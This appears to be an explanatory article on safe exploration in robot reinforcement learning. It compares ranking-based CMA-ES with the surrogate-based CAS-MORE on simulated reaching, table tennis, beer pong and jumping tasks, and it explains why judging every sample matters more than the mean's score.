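# Safe exploration in robot reinforcement learning: judging every sample, not only the mean

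## How a robot learns from trial episodes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score and changes its behaviour to raise later scores. A real robot, unlike a simulated one, can damage itself while learning, and an arm that hits a wall even once may need a new gearbox. Safe exploration is the study of how a robot can try unfamiliar behaviour without harming itself, its surroundings or people nearby.

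*A Survey on Policy Search for Robotics* (Deisenroth, Neumann and Peters, 2013) explains that textbook reinforcement learning suits robots badly. It lets the learner explore freely, which can easily damage the hardware. Each trial also wears the machine a little and usually needs a person standing by. The survey covers policy search, a family of methods that roboticists often prefer. A policy is the rule that turns the robot's situation into motor commands. In policy search, the rule has a fixed form with adjustable numbers, called policy parameters, and learning means finding good values for them.

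### One round of learning

Many robot tasks, such as a throw, a tennis stroke or a jump, have a natural end. One complete attempt is called an episode, or trial, and at its end the robot receives a score, called the fitness or return. The return is often a sum of small rewards and penalties, such as a penalty for energy use at every time step plus a final penalty for how far the hand stopped from its goal. It can also be a single measurement of the whole attempt. For throwing a ball at a target, Deisenroth and colleagues suggest the negative of the closest distance between ball and target, so that closer throws score higher.

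In *Robust Black-Box Optimization for Stochastic Search and Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Hüttenrauch and Neumann (2024) train a simulated arm with five joints to reach into a narrow hole. The arm's motion comes from a movement primitive, a formula that turns a few weights per joint into a complete smooth trajectory, which an ordinary feedback controller then follows. This arm has three weights per joint, so 15 numbers describe the movement. Other common designs use five to twenty weights per joint.

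The algorithm holds a search distribution, here a Gaussian over sets of 15 policy parameters. The mean is the current best guess, and the covariance matrix determines how far samples stray from it and which parameters tend to vary together. The algorithm draws 64 samples, and the arm runs each one as an episode of 200 time steps, which receives a score. The algorithm then moves the mean towards the samples that scored well, adjusts the covariance, and draws the next 64. It repeats this until the distribution settles or the allotted trials run out. The engineer then usually reports the final mean as the learned solution.

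A hundred rounds of 64 episodes each make 6,400 episodes. The arm executes a sample in every episode and may never execute the mean itself.

### Varying the parameters or varying the actions

A robot needs variation in its behavior to learn, and a designer can add it in two places. A step-based method adds new random noise to the motor command at every time step. An episodic method, such as the one above, adds random noise to the policy parameters once, before the movement starts, and adds none during the movement.

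Deisenroth and colleagues give several reasons why the episodic choice often suits a robot better. Independent noise at each step makes the commands jump, which can damage the machine. The robot's mechanics also smooth out much of this jitter, so its effect on the score is hard to estimate. A lucky sequence of random changes may also produce a movement that the policy cannot reproduce without the noise. Noise in the parameters gives each episode a different, smooth movement that the robot can repeat.

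A step-based method can credit each action with the rewards that came after it, whereas an episodic method has only one number for the entire attempt, and that number varies more when the episode is longer or the system is more random. According to the survey, learning with step-based noise is also sometimes less likely to get stuck at a poor local solution, and the better choice depends on the problem. The survey also reports that a full covariance matrix becomes hard to estimate at around 50 parameters. A matrix of that size has 1,275 separate variances and covariances, compared with 120 for 15 parameters. Movement primitives keep the number of parameters small enough for episodic learning to work.

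An individual trial can still be unsafe. The arm may follow a smooth path into a table, and the learning algorithm does not correct the movement partway through, because the parameters stay fixed until the episode ends.

### CMA-ES, the standard ranking-based algorithm

Episodic algorithms differ mainly in how they turn a batch of scores into a new search distribution. They are usually compared with the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). *The Modular CMA-ES* (de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the most widely used algorithms for continuous black-box optimisation, in which the algorithm can use only the scores at the points it has tried.

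*The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) describes a loop in which each sample is x = m + σz, where m is the mean, σ is the overall step size and z is drawn at random from a Gaussian with covariance matrix C. The robot runs the samples, and the algorithm ranks them from best to worst. The new mean is a weighted average of the better samples, typically the top half. Higher-ranked samples get larger weights, and the weights sum to one.

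Next comes the shape of the bell. For each selected sample the algorithm takes the step that led to it from the old mean, y = (x − m)/σ, and blends these steps into the covariance matrix:

C(new) = (1 − c)·C + c·Σ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ

Here c is a learning rate between zero and one, and the wᵢ are the ranking weights. If the good samples all lay in one direction, the bell stretches that way, and the next batch contains more steps like them. The update measures steps from the old mean because, as Hansen shows, measuring from the new mean on a steady slope would shrink the spread in the direction of progress, and the search could stall early.

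A separate rule controls the step size σ, increasing it when recent moves of the mean point the same way and decreasing it when they cancel out. The full version of the algorithm also uses the path of the mean to update C and gives the worst samples negative weights in that update, but those weights also depend on rank.

CMA-ES is a ranking-based algorithm, so it uses only the order of the scores. Hansen counts this as a strength, and for pure optimisation it is one, because the search behaves identically under any rescaling that preserves the order, and a single extreme score cannot distort it. On a robot, the same property is a drawback, because a batch that scores 90, 80, 70 and 60 leads to the same update as one that scores 90, 80, 70 and −5,000, even though the last sample may have snapped a joint. Hüttenrauch and Neumann's main complaint about ranking methods, in *Regret-Aware Black-Box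 Optimization with Natural Gradients, Trust-Regions and Entropy Control* (2022), is that they typically find a high-quality mean but can produce poor samples along the way.

### Gaussian processes: a prediction with an error bar

Unlike CMA-ES in its basic form, a Gaussian process makes predictions about parameters that the robot has not tried. This statistical model uses the results of past trials to give a predicted value for any new setting and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is.

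The model rests on the idea that similar settings give similar results. A covariance function, or kernel, expresses how similar. A popular choice is

k(x, x′) = s²·exp(−(x − x′)²/2l²)

which equals s² when two settings coincide and fades towards zero as the distance between them grows past the length l. Let K be the table of kernel values between all pairs of past trials, with the measurement noise added on its diagonal, let k* be the list of kernel values between the new setting and each past trial, and let y be the list of past results. The prediction is then k*ᵀK⁻¹y, a weighted sum of past results in which distant trials have negligible effect. The variance is k** − k*ᵀK⁻¹k*. Its first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is the part that the data remove.

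Ebden (2008), in *Gaussian Processes for Regression*, works through a small example. Six noisy measurements lie between x = −1.5 and x = 0, and the task is to predict the value at x = 0.2. The kernel value is 1.58 for the nearest measurement and 0.38 for the farthest. The prediction is 0.95 with a variance of 0.21, so the 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard deviations either side, runs from about 0.05 to 1.85. Far from the data, say at x = 4, the measurements contribute almost nothing, so the prediction returns to the model's default of zero and the interval widens to roughly −2.6 to 2.6.

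Whether a setting is safe depends more on the end of its interval nearer to danger than on its predicted value. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) uses x for a robot's control parameters and models both performance and safety quantities, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during a trial. The robot can then try only settings whose whole interval is on the safe side of the limit. If the lower limit in Ebden's example were 0.5, the setting x = 0.2 would fail because its interval extends below 0.5, even though its predicted value is nearly twice that.

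The interval depends on the kernel, and Ebden warns that badly chosen kernel parameters make the result nonsense. On a robot, the worrying mistake is a length l that is too long, because the model then gives narrow intervals in regions that no trial has covered. Sigaud and Stulp (2018) note in *Policy Search in Continuous Action Domains* that the method needs few trials but copes poorly with many parameters.

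### Four measures of the same search

F(x) is the average score that a policy with parameters x would get over many runs. Four quantities describe how a search is going.

- **Fitness at the mean** is F(m), the score when the robot runs the centre of the search distribution. In practice engineers estimate it from one run or a few.
- **Expected fitness** is the average of F(x) over all the samples that the search distribution would produce.
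- **Regret** is the score of the best possible solution minus the expected fitness. It measures how much worse the trials are, on average, than they could be.
- **Failure rate** is the share of samples in a batch that end in an unsafe evaluation, meaning a trial that breaks a safety constraint. A safety constraint is a limit on a measured quantity such as force or distance.

A made-up task shows how much these can differ. An arm pushes a cup towards a table edge 100 cm away. The score is the distance the cup travels in centimetres, or zero if it falls off. The policy has one parameter, the length of the push, and the search distribution has a standard deviation of 2 cm.

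| | Mean push of 98 cm | Mean push of 94 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness at the mean | 98 | 94 |
| Expected fitness | about 82 | about 94 |
| Regret | about 18 | about 6 |
| Failure rate | 16% | 0.1% |

The longer push has the better mean, but it drops about ten cups in every batch of 64, while the shorter push drops about one cup every twelve batches.

If a fall scores −1,000 instead of zero, the expected fitness of the longer push drops to about −77, so an algorithm that maximises expected fitness would shift to shorter pushes. A ranking-based update does not change, because the fallen cups were already ranked last. If the best half of the batch carry equal weight, the mean still moves from 98 to about 98.5 cm, nearer the edge. The selected pushes also lie closer together than the batch did, so the spread narrows. Whether fewer cups fall in later batches depends on whether the spread or the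 remaining distance to the edge shrinks faster.

### How the mean's score can mislead about safety

The simplest problem in the cup task is that the samples spread around the mean, so some land where the mean does not. Even when the mean scores well, almost any failure rate is possible, depending on how wide the distribution is and how close the danger is. Hüttenrauch and Neumann observe that the standard benchmarks for black-box optimisers typically measure only the fitness of the mean, not the quality of the samples. That is reasonable for test functions on a computer, where a terrible sample uses only one function evaluation, but it is a poor practice on hardware.

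Luck is another source of error. On a real robot, the same policy parameters rarely earn the same score twice, because sensors are noisy and a ball never arrives at quite the same speed. A single noisy evaluation therefore gives, as Sigaud and Stulp put it, only partial information about the parameters. Picking out the top scorers makes the error worse. If 64 samples are all equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score will still be about 23 points above the true value on average, and a ranking-based algorithm will move towards that sample. The reported score of the mean can also be lucky if it comes from one run. Repeating each trial and averaging would help, but every repeat is another physical episode that adds wear and could cause an accident.

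Finally, the score may leave out the damage. Berkenkamp and colleagues give the example of a high-gain controller, which reacts very strongly to small errors. It can follow a path with a low average error, and so score well, while overshooting and demanding more from the motors than their limits allow. Taking more samples, reducing noise or switching from the mean to the expected fitness does not help, because the scores being averaged omit the harm. Berkenkamp and colleagues instead keep each safety constraint separate from the performance score and measure both in every trial. The failure rate then counts only violations of those constraints, so it includes slow harm such as gear wear only if the engineers have found a way to measure it.

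## A simulated arm whose mean does well while its samples collide

Hüttenrauch and Neumann designed a simulated task in which an arm reaches into a hole, to compare how risky different algorithms are during learning. In this task, the mean can perform well even when its samples collide.

The arm has five links, each 1 m long, and moves in a vertical plane. It starts out pointing straight up. A hole 20 cm wide and 1 m deep lies 2 m from its base. The hand must reach as far down the hole as it can without the arm touching the ground or the hole's walls. The arm can swing freely above ground, but inside the hole even a small error causes a collision.

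### A score with a cliff

At each moment the task score takes one of three forms:

- exp(−d) while the hand is above ground and the arm has touched nothing
- 1 + depth once the hand is inside the hole and the arm has touched nothing
- 0.25·exp(−d) if the arm collides

Here d is the distance in metres from the hand to a point 10 cm below the entrance. At the start, with the hand 5 m up, the score is about 0.004. It rises to 0.9 at the entrance and to 1.999 at 1 mm above the bottom. Touching the bottom cuts it to 0.25·exp(−0.9), or about 0.10, which is lower than the score at the entrance.

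An episode ends after 200 time steps or at the first collision. With the dense reward, the arm receives the task score at every step, minus 0.01 times the sum of the squared motor commands. With the sparse reward, it receives the task score only at the end and loses 0.001 times the same sum at every step. The dense reward favours fast movements that waste energy, because every step spent deep in the hole earns nearly 2 points. It also makes the penalty for a collision depend on timing, since the arm loses up to 200 points by colliding halfway through the episode but only about 1.9 by colliding at the last step.

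Hüttenrauch and Neumann ran both rewards with and without noise, which gives four settings. In the noisy settings, the depth of the hole varies between 0.98 and 1.02 m from episode to episode, so a movement that stops at 0.99 m hits the bottom in one episode out of four.

### One parameter: how deep to reach

Suppose the only policy parameter is the depth at which the hand stops. The search distribution has a standard deviation of 0.03 m, the hole is exactly 1 m deep, and motor effort carries no penalty.

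| Mean depth | Fitness at the mean | Expected fitness | Collisions per 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 m | 1.97 | 1.67 | 10 |
| 0.94 m | 1.94 | 1.90 | 1.5 |
| 0.924 m | 1.92 | 1.91 | 0.35 |

With the mean at 0.97 m, the bottom is one standard deviation away, so about 16% of the samples hit it and score 0.10. The other 84% score 1.96 on average, so the overall average is 1.67. Moving the mean up by 3 cm lowers the mean's own score by 0.03 but raises the expected fitness by 0.23.

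The last row shows the best result any mean can achieve with this spread. Above 0.924 m, the arm loses more from its shallower reach than it gains from avoiding collisions. Even at 0.924 m, about one trial in 180 hits the bottom.

A narrower spread would also help. With a mean of 0.97 m and a standard deviation of 0.01 m, the expected fitness is almost 1.97 and the arm collides about once in 740 trials. An algorithm that maximises expected fitness can therefore gain by moving the mean away from danger, reducing the spread, or both.

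### What spread costs under a quadratic model

For a score that is a quadratic function of the policy parameters, the cost of the spread has an exact formula. Write the score as

f(x) = −½xᵀAx + aᵀx + a₀

where the matrix A describes how sharply the score curves downwards in each direction. A sample is x = m + z, where m is the mean and z is a random step with average zero and covariance matrix Σ. Substituting gives

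f(m + z) = f(m) + (a − Am)ᵀz − ½zᵀAz

Averaged over many samples, the middle term vanishes, because steps in opposite directions cancel. The average of zᵀAz is the trace of AΣ, which is the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries. So

expected fitness = f(m) − ½tr(AΣ)

Spread lowers the expected fitness most in the directions where the fitness curves most sharply. If two parameters have curvatures of 200 and 2, and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the spread in the first lowers the expected fitness by 1 point and the spread in the second lowers it by 0.01. An algorithm that maximises expected fitness would reduce the spread mainly in the first parameter and could keep exploring with the second.

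The trace term does not depend on m, so if the score were quadratic, the best mean would be the peak of f, however wide the spread. The hole is different because its score has a cliff at the bottom, which no quadratic can reproduce. An algorithm that uses a quadratic can still move the mean away from the cliff, because it fits the quadratic to the scores of all the samples, including those that collided.

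In the one-parameter example, the true score rises with depth at the mean of 0.97 m. But a quadratic fitted by least squares to many samples falls there by about 0.14 points per centimetre, because the collisions lower the fit on the deeper side. The quadratic peaks at about 0.94 m.

On the same samples, the equal-weight ranking update from the cup example would move the mean about 0.7 cm deeper. If the spread stayed the same, the next batch would contain 14 or 15 collisions instead of ten.

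### How MORE updates the search distribution

In *Model-Based Relative Entropy Stochastic Search*, Abdolmaleki, Lioutikov and colleagues (2015) introduced MORE, an algorithm that uses such a quadratic to maximise expected fitness.

In each round, MORE draws samples, collects their scores and fits a quadratic to them as a surrogate for the true score. The surrogate needs to be accurate only near the current samples, and it smooths out some of the noise because the fit combines many trials. For 15 parameters, a full quadratic has 136 coefficients: one constant, 15 slopes and 120 curvature terms.

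MORE then looks for the Gaussian with the highest expected fitness under the surrogate. Without further limits, the answer would be a single point at the surrogate's peak, where tr(AΣ) is zero. The search would stop exploring, possibly at a peak that exists only in the surrogate. MORE therefore limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old distributions. This quantity measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. For Gaussians over n parameters it is

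KL = ½[(m′ − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(m′ − m) + tr(Σ⁻¹Σ′) − n + ln(|Σ|/|Σ′|)]

where the primes mark the new mean and covariance. The first term measures how far the mean moves relative to the old spread, and the others measure the change in the spread's size and shape.

For a quadratic surrogate, the new distribution has an exact solution. Its inverse covariance is

Σ′⁻¹ = (ηΣ⁻¹ + A)/(η + ω)

The algorithm computes η from the KL limit and ω from a limit on entropy, which grows with the spread of the distribution. A larger η keeps the new distribution closer to the old one and gives the surrogate less influence.

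The entropy limit is necessary because reducing the spread is usually the quickest way to raise the expected fitness in the next round. Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that this reduction often uses up most of the KL allowance, so the search narrows before it has found a good solution. They therefore let the entropy fall by at most 1% of its remaining distance to a fixed minimum in each round. In a simpler reaching task, a limit of 4% made the search settle too early, and a limit of 0.001% made learning very slow.

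Abdolmaleki and colleagues also ran the first version of the hole task, with a wider hole of 35 cm and 30 policy parameters. MORE found much better solutions than CMA-ES. The learning curves show the average return, which includes a collision penalty, but not a separate count of collisions.

### What CAS-MORE changes

Hüttenrauch and Neumann found that a single KL limit gives poor control over the search. When they raised it so that the mean could move faster, most of the additional change went into the covariance, and learning became unstable. Their version, Coordinate-Ascent MORE with Step Size Adaptation (CAS-MORE), updates the mean and covariance separately, holding one fixed while it changes the other. Each update has its own KL limit, which in the hole task is 0.05 for the mean and 0.005 for the covariance.

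In the one-parameter example, a limit of 0.05 lets the mean move by √(2 × 0.05), or about 0.32 standard deviations. This is about 0.95 cm, so the mean can move back from 0.97 m to just over 0.96 m. The covariance limit lets the standard deviation shrink by about 7%, from 3 cm to 2.8 cm. Together, these small changes reduce the expected number of collisions in the next batch from ten to five. With 15 parameters, the limits apply to the combined change in all of them, so a single parameter usually moves less.

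CAS-MORE also replaces the fixed entropy schedule with a rule like the step-size control in CMA-ES. The rule widens the spread when the mean's recent moves point in similar directions and narrows it when they cancel out. With the settings for the robot tasks and 15 parameters, the rule can narrow the spread by at most 0.7% per round, apart from any change made by the covariance update.

The original MORE could only reduce the entropy, so it needed a wide enough spread at the start. Hüttenrauch and Neumann point out that robots often need to start with a small spread, because wide initial exploration can produce costly or dangerous samples. CAS-MORE can start close to a movement that engineers already trust and widen the search when the mean makes steady progress. But the widening rule responds only to the mean's moves, so a long run of progress towards a cliff would also increase the spread,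 until collisions changed the surrogate.

The last change is in how CAS-MORE fits the surrogate. The original MORE first compresses the parameters into fewer dimensions with a slow procedure based on random sampling. CAS-MORE uses ordinary least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients, and reuses trials from earlier rounds. It starts with slopes only, adds one curvature per parameter, and fits the full quadratic once it has at least 10% more trials than coefficients. For 15 parameters that takes 150 trials, which the arm completes in the third batch of 64.

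### Results in the four settings

Hüttenrauch and Neumann plotted four measures during learning: the fitness at the mean; the average return of the samples, which estimates the expected fitness; the share of episodes that ended in a collision, which is the failure rate; and the final distance between the hand and the bottom of the hole. The curves cover about 12 million time steps, equivalent to 60,000 full-length episodes.

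The comparison covers CAS-MORE, CMA-ES, BBRL-TRPL and PPO. BBRL-TRPL is an episodic method that uses gradient steps to improve the average return, with the same two KL limits as CAS-MORE. PPO is a widely used step-based method in which a neural network sets the joint torques at every time step.

| Setting | CAS-MORE | CMA-ES | BBRL-TRPL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense reward, no noise | Reaches into the hole and avoids collisions | Better mean, but samples often collide | Similar to CAS-MORE | Does not reach in consistently |
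| Dense reward, noise | Stays slightly further from the bottom | Soon settles on a solution that collides | Hardly affected by the noise | Still poor |
| Sparse reward, no noise | Good in run after run | Varies from run to run | Good, but slightly worse than CAS-MORE | Fails |
| Sparse reward, noise | Best mean and best samples | Consistently collides | Slightly worse than CAS-MORE | Fails |

The difference between how the mean and the samples perform is clearest with dense reward and no noise. The mean found by CMA-ES reaches closer to the bottom than CAS-MORE's and earns a higher score, but CMA-ES often draws samples that hit the walls during the search. Noise in the scoring cannot explain this, because the same parameters always earn the same score. CMA-ES is the better choice if only the mean matters, but CAS-MORE is probably better if collisions could damage the arm.

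With noise, the mean of CMA-ES also fails. A sample that happens to meet a deep hole gets a high rank, so the search keeps moving towards the bottom until the mean collides. In these settings, even testing only the mean would reveal the problem, if it were run several times.

The results for the sparse reward without noise are harder to interpret. CMA-ES's results vary from run to run, and Hüttenrauch and Neumann suggest that good solutions lie far from the initial parameters. If so, the difficulty would be in finding the hole at all, which is separate from how an algorithm behaves near the bottom.

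With the dense reward, PPO quickly moves the hand to the entrance but doesn't reliably reach in. Individual runs often find a movement that works and soon lose it. Two other step-based methods, SAC and TD-3, never learn to reach into the hole. An algorithm that never gets near the bottom can have few collisions there, so a low failure rate means little unless the return is also good.

An earlier version of the experiment, in the 2022 preprint by Hüttenrauch and Neumann, gave similar results with 60 samples per round and 25 runs. It also included XNES, another ranking-based algorithm. Without noise, CMA-ES and XNES produced poor samples, and in some runs their means moved onto the ground late in the search, causing sudden drops in the score. The samples from CAS-MORE rarely collided, but in this version it solved the noise-free task only when extreme scores were treated specially. With noise,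 CAS-MORE had a more cautious mean and a higher average return than the ranking methods.

### How much of the difference comes from ranking

Hüttenrauch and Neumann attribute the difference mainly to ranking, and the results for XNES support them. But CAS-MORE also differs from CMA-ES in that it has explicit KL limits, reuses old trials and fits a surrogate. The most direct test would be to replace the scores in CAS-MORE with ranks and change nothing else, and none of the experiments does this.

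The results for the other algorithms in the comparison show that using actual scores is not enough if the updates are too large or the surrogate fits badly. BBRL-TRPL uses the actual scores and KL limits without a quadratic surrogate, and it performs almost as well as CAS-MORE, so a surrogate is not essential. BBRL-PPO, a version without those limits, fails to reach into the hole. The original MORE also uses the actual scores and a KL limit, but it fails on the narrow hole with the dense reward. When Hüttenrauch and Neumann gave it the simpler least-squares surrogate, it performed about as well as CAS-MORE in that setting without noise.

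Hüttenrauch and Neumann chose a reward that rises towards the bottom and then drops suddenly, to show how the algorithms handle risk. The best mean therefore lies right next to the worst outcome. The same algorithms could differ much less on a task with a broad, flat optimum far from any danger.

The 2024 curves may hide some of the danger because they show the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs. With 20 runs, this leaves out the five best and the five worst at each point. It gives a stable comparison of typical performance, but someone who owns one robot also needs to know about the run with the most collisions. The preprint instead plots the median with the 5% and 95% quantiles, which makes bad runs easier to see.

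BBRL-TRPL takes about 0.43 seconds to compute an update, compared with 0.011 seconds for CAS-MORE and 0.006 for CMA-ES. The gap is important in a fast simulation but would hardly be noticeable on a real arm, where 64 trials of ten seconds each take more than ten minutes.

### When only the final point matters

An engineer using a computer model to choose the shape of a pump needs only one good shape, however bad the other candidates were. The Black-Box Optimization Benchmark (BBOB), a set of 24 test functions, suits this kind of problem. It is part of COCO, a platform for comparing optimisation algorithms.

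*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) uses a single performance measure, runtime, defined as the number of function evaluations an algorithm needs to first reach a target value. Runtime does not depend on the computer or programming language, and it allows statements such as "this algorithm is seven times faster".

COCO's own rule differs slightly from the scoring of the mean that Hüttenrauch and Neumann describe, and is even more lenient toward bad samples. The companion paper, *COCO: Performance Assessment* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), explains that the score on a noise-free problem is the best value seen so far among the solutions that satisfy all constraints. One excellent sample in a batch of 64 therefore counts in full, even if the other 63 would have wrecked a machine.

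For noisy problems, the companion paper proposes a score close to the best value in a window of recent evaluations. After 1,000 evaluations, the window contains 24 of them, and the score is their first percentile. *Anytime Performance Assessment in Blackbox Optimization Benchmarking*, a later paper on the same approach, still relies only on runtime and extends the discussion to noise and constraints.

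Hüttenrauch and Neumann also tested CAS-MORE on BBOB's deterministic test functions, where they accept that only the final point matters. It was faster than CMA-ES on several functions, including the Rosenbrock function, a long curved valley. It was slower on the Attractive Sector function, which a quadratic fits badly, and it often settled on a local optimum on the many-peaked Rastrigin function. They judge the two algorithms comparable overall, so the large difference in the hole task could not have been predicted from the BBOB results.

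Judging a search by all its samples can also have a drawback. Every poor sample lowers expected fitness, even one that would have led to a better solution elsewhere. An algorithm that maximises expected fitness may therefore stay at a nearby local optimum while a wider search finds a better one. For the Rastrigin function, Hüttenrauch and Neumann recommend drawing more samples per round, which is much easier on a computer than on a robot.

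The right measure depends on where the arm learns. If it learns entirely in simulation and engineers copy only the mean to the real machine, the simulated collisions do no harm. The mean still needs some margin, because a real hole may be 2 cm shallower than the simulated one. If the real arm does the search, runtime leaves out the harm each collision does. Engineers could keep runtime as the measure but include all the working time each trial takes up. A collision that stopped work for an hour would then count as much as 360 trials of ten seconds.

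### Simulated collisions and real damage

The experiments are all simulated, and Hüttenrauch and Neumann call their model of the reaching arm rather crude. They use collisions as a proxy for damage. The score depends on where the hand was when the arm collided, but not on the speed or force of the impact. A light touch on the wall counts as much towards the failure rate as one hard enough to break a joint. A method with more collisions could therefore do less damage to a real arm if its collisions were gentler.

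The number of trials is also far more than most laboratories would run on one robot. 60,000 episodes of ten seconds each would take about a week of continuous movement. A 1% failure rate would look close to zero on a plot but would mean 600 collisions.

Maximising expected fitness does not enforce a safety constraint, because high scores on other trials can outweigh a rare collision. In the one-parameter example, samples drawn around the best mean still hit the bottom about once in 180 trials. If a collision scored −100 instead of 0.10, the best mean would move up to about 0.89 m and its samples would collide about once in 14,000 trials. The rate would never reach zero, because a Gaussian always gives some probability to samples beyond the bottom. CAS-MORE's optional clipping of extreme scores would also weaken so large a penalty. The designer must also decide how to weigh a broken arm against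 centimetres of depth, which is hard to do before any damage has occurred. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid this comparison by giving each safety constraint its own limit.

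## How noise favours lucky samples in table tennis, beer pong and jumping

Hüttenrauch and Neumann explain that even the mean of CMA-ES ends up colliding in the noisy hole task because rankings favour samples that got lucky once.

### One lucky trial in a hole of varying depth

Take the one-parameter example again, but let the depth of the hole vary uniformly between 0.98 and 1.02 m, as in the noisy settings.

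A sample that stops at 0.97 m never touches the bottom and always scores 1.97. A sample that aims for 1.01 m avoids the bottom only if the hole is deeper than that, which happens in one episode out of four. It then scores 2.01 and outranks every safe sample. In the other three episodes it hits the bottom and scores about 0.10. Its expected fitness is 0.25 × 2.01 + 0.75 × 0.10, or about 0.58.

If a batch contains eight samples near 1.01 m, on average two will survive and six will collide. The eight scores average 0.58, so a surrogate fitted to all of them has a low value at that depth. A ranking-based algorithm puts the two survivors at the top and the other six at the bottom, where basic CMA-ES gives them no weight. The mean therefore moves towards the survivors.

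This pull weakens as the mean goes deeper, because fewer samples survive. For a large batch with a fixed standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the depth at which the mean stops moving can be calculated:

| Update rule | Mean settles at | Episodes that collide | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected fitness | 0.97 m | 0.1% | 1.97 |
| Rank, best half weighted equally | just under 1.00 m | 43% | 1.2 |
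| Rank, logarithmic weights | 1.01 m | about 74% | 0.6 |

Logarithmic weights, the usual choice in CMA-ES, give the top few ranks most of the influence, so they reward lucky samples more than equal weights do. A narrower spread makes both ranking rules settle even deeper, because all the samples in the batch then have nearly the same chance of surviving, and the order of the survivors depends only on how deep they went.

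### When a ranking can cope with noise

Many roboticists have instead held that rankings cope well with noise. *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (Chatzilygeroudis, Rama and colleagues, 2017) uses CMA-ES for this reason. Its algorithm, Black-DROPS, learns a model of the robot from a few real episodes and then searches for a good policy inside the model. Each simulated run gives a noisy score, and CMA-ES ranks the policies on one run each.

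They argue that a precise ranking is unnecessary, because it only matters whether a sample belongs to the best group. Errors should occur only near the boundary of that group, and averaging the selected samples smooths them out. CMA-ES also tries many similar samples around the mean, which has much the same effect as repeating one of them. The argument depends on the noise averaging to zero for every policy.

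It works well if the noise also has the same size and shape for every sample. A better sample is then always more likely to rank high. Individual updates vary with luck, but on average they still favour better samples.

The noise in the hole task averages zero too. The sample at 1.01 m scores 1.43 above its expected fitness of 0.58 in one episode out of four and 0.48 below it in the other three. But samples at 0.97 m have no noise, and a sample at 1.01 m that survives moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top, far across the boundary. Averaging many scores would give the expected 0.58, but averaging many ranks still rewards the chance of a very good result.

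In Black-DROPS, an unlucky run inside the model wastes only computing time. But the policy the search finds still runs on the real robot, so the same bias could matter there if the model contained a cliff.

### Table tennis

Hüttenrauch and Neumann tested their algorithms on three more simulated tasks with noise. In table tennis, an arm with seven joints learns a forehand smash. The ball always starts from the same place, but its speed towards the robot varies. The arm must return it as close as possible to the far edge of the table. The policy has 14 parameters, two weights for each joint.

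The table tennis score also drops sharply at the edge of the table. In the 2024 journal version, a ball that lands in the last 5 cm of the table earns up to 18 points, compared with less than 5 elsewhere on the table and at most 1.5 on the floor. A slightly faster ball can therefore turn the best possible stroke into one of the worst. Hüttenrauch and Neumann say a robust strategy allows for the uncertain speed and aims for a spot not too close to the edge.

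CAS-MORE consistently lands about 90% of balls in the target zone, the last 10 cm of the table, while CMA-ES and BBRL-TRPL land only about 60%. BBRL-TRPL uses the actual scores, so ranking cannot be the only reason for poor results. Hüttenrauch and Neumann attribute CAS-MORE's success to the exact way it computes its updates from the surrogate. The version of MORE with the simpler least-squares surrogate also does well, which supports this explanation.

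The 2022 preprint also gives a figure of about 60% for CMA-ES, but it measures something easier:

| | Preprint, 2022 | Journal version, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per round | 55 | 64 |
| Starting movement | A forehand that misses the ball | None, learned from scratch |
| KL limit on the mean | 1 | 0.05 |
| What counts as success | Ball lands on the opponent's side | Ball lands in the last 10 cm |
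| CAS-MORE | Nearly every ball | About 90% |
| CMA-ES | About 60% | About 60% |
| Others at about 60% | XNES | BBRL-TRPL |

In the preprint, both algorithms that reach only 60% use rankings, and Hüttenrauch and Neumann say that ranking biases the search towards "lucky" scores. The comparison is less clear in the journal version because of BBRL-TRPL.

A ball on the floor does no damage, so these percentages measure how reliable the samples are, not how safe. Maximising expected fitness also does not make an algorithm cautious in this task. With the journal version's scores, aiming for the last 5 cm of the table scores higher on average than landing safely elsewhere on it, even if nearly four in five balls miss the table. CAS-MORE succeeds so often because it finds a stroke with some margin for error, but with different scoring, a stroke that often misses could be the best choice.

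### Beer pong and the hopper jump

In beer pong, the same arm throws a ball that must bounce on the table at least once and then land in a cup. The ball is fixed to the last joint, so six joints do the throwing, and the policy has 12 parameters. Noise changes the ball's speed at release. Hüttenrauch and Neumann designed this noise so that no cautious strategy exists and some throws always miss.

In the preprint, CMA-ES and XNES find a good mean for this task, but the samples from CAS-MORE are significantly better. This fits the difference between the two kinds of noise. If every good throw is about equally uncertain, there is no riskier region where lucky samples could pull the mean. The spread of the search distribution still causes additional misses, but these have little effect on the rankings.

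The journal version compares more algorithms, and CAS-MORE best balances learning speed and final performance. The original MORE does better than the version with the least-squares surrogate, the reverse of the table tennis result. BBRL-PPO gets close to a good throw and then moves away from it, presumably because its updates are too large. The step-based methods never find a good throw.

The hopper jump appears only in the journal version. A simulated one-legged robot must jump onto a box whose height and distance vary slightly. The task has nine parameters, three weights for each of three joints. A good solution folds the leg completely and then straightens it in one explosive movement. With CAS-MORE, the robot learns to jump high enough to avoid any risk of catching the edge of the box.

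One part of the score is more than 10 points if the robot's body peaks at 2 m and it lands upright, but only about 4 if it topples over on the box. CMA-ES improves quickly at first, then fails once the noise directly affects the jump. Only CAS-MORE, BBRL-TRPL and MORE with the least-squares surrogate solve the task. CAS-MORE needs fewer samples and less computing time than BBRL-TRPL, and its results vary less between runs than those of the other MORE version.

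CMA-ES fails at jumping much as it does in the hole task. A jump that barely clears the box works when the box happens to be low or well placed, but otherwise the robot catches the edge. Of the three tasks, jumping also carries the most realistic risk of damage, because a legged robot that falls off a box can break.

### Repeating each trial

One remedy for a lucky score is to run the sample several times and average the results. Averaging n independent trials divides the standard deviation of the noise by the square root of n. With five trials, the sample at 1.01 m can outrank the one at 0.97 m only if it avoids failure in all five. The chance of that is about one in a thousand, compared with one in four for a single trial.

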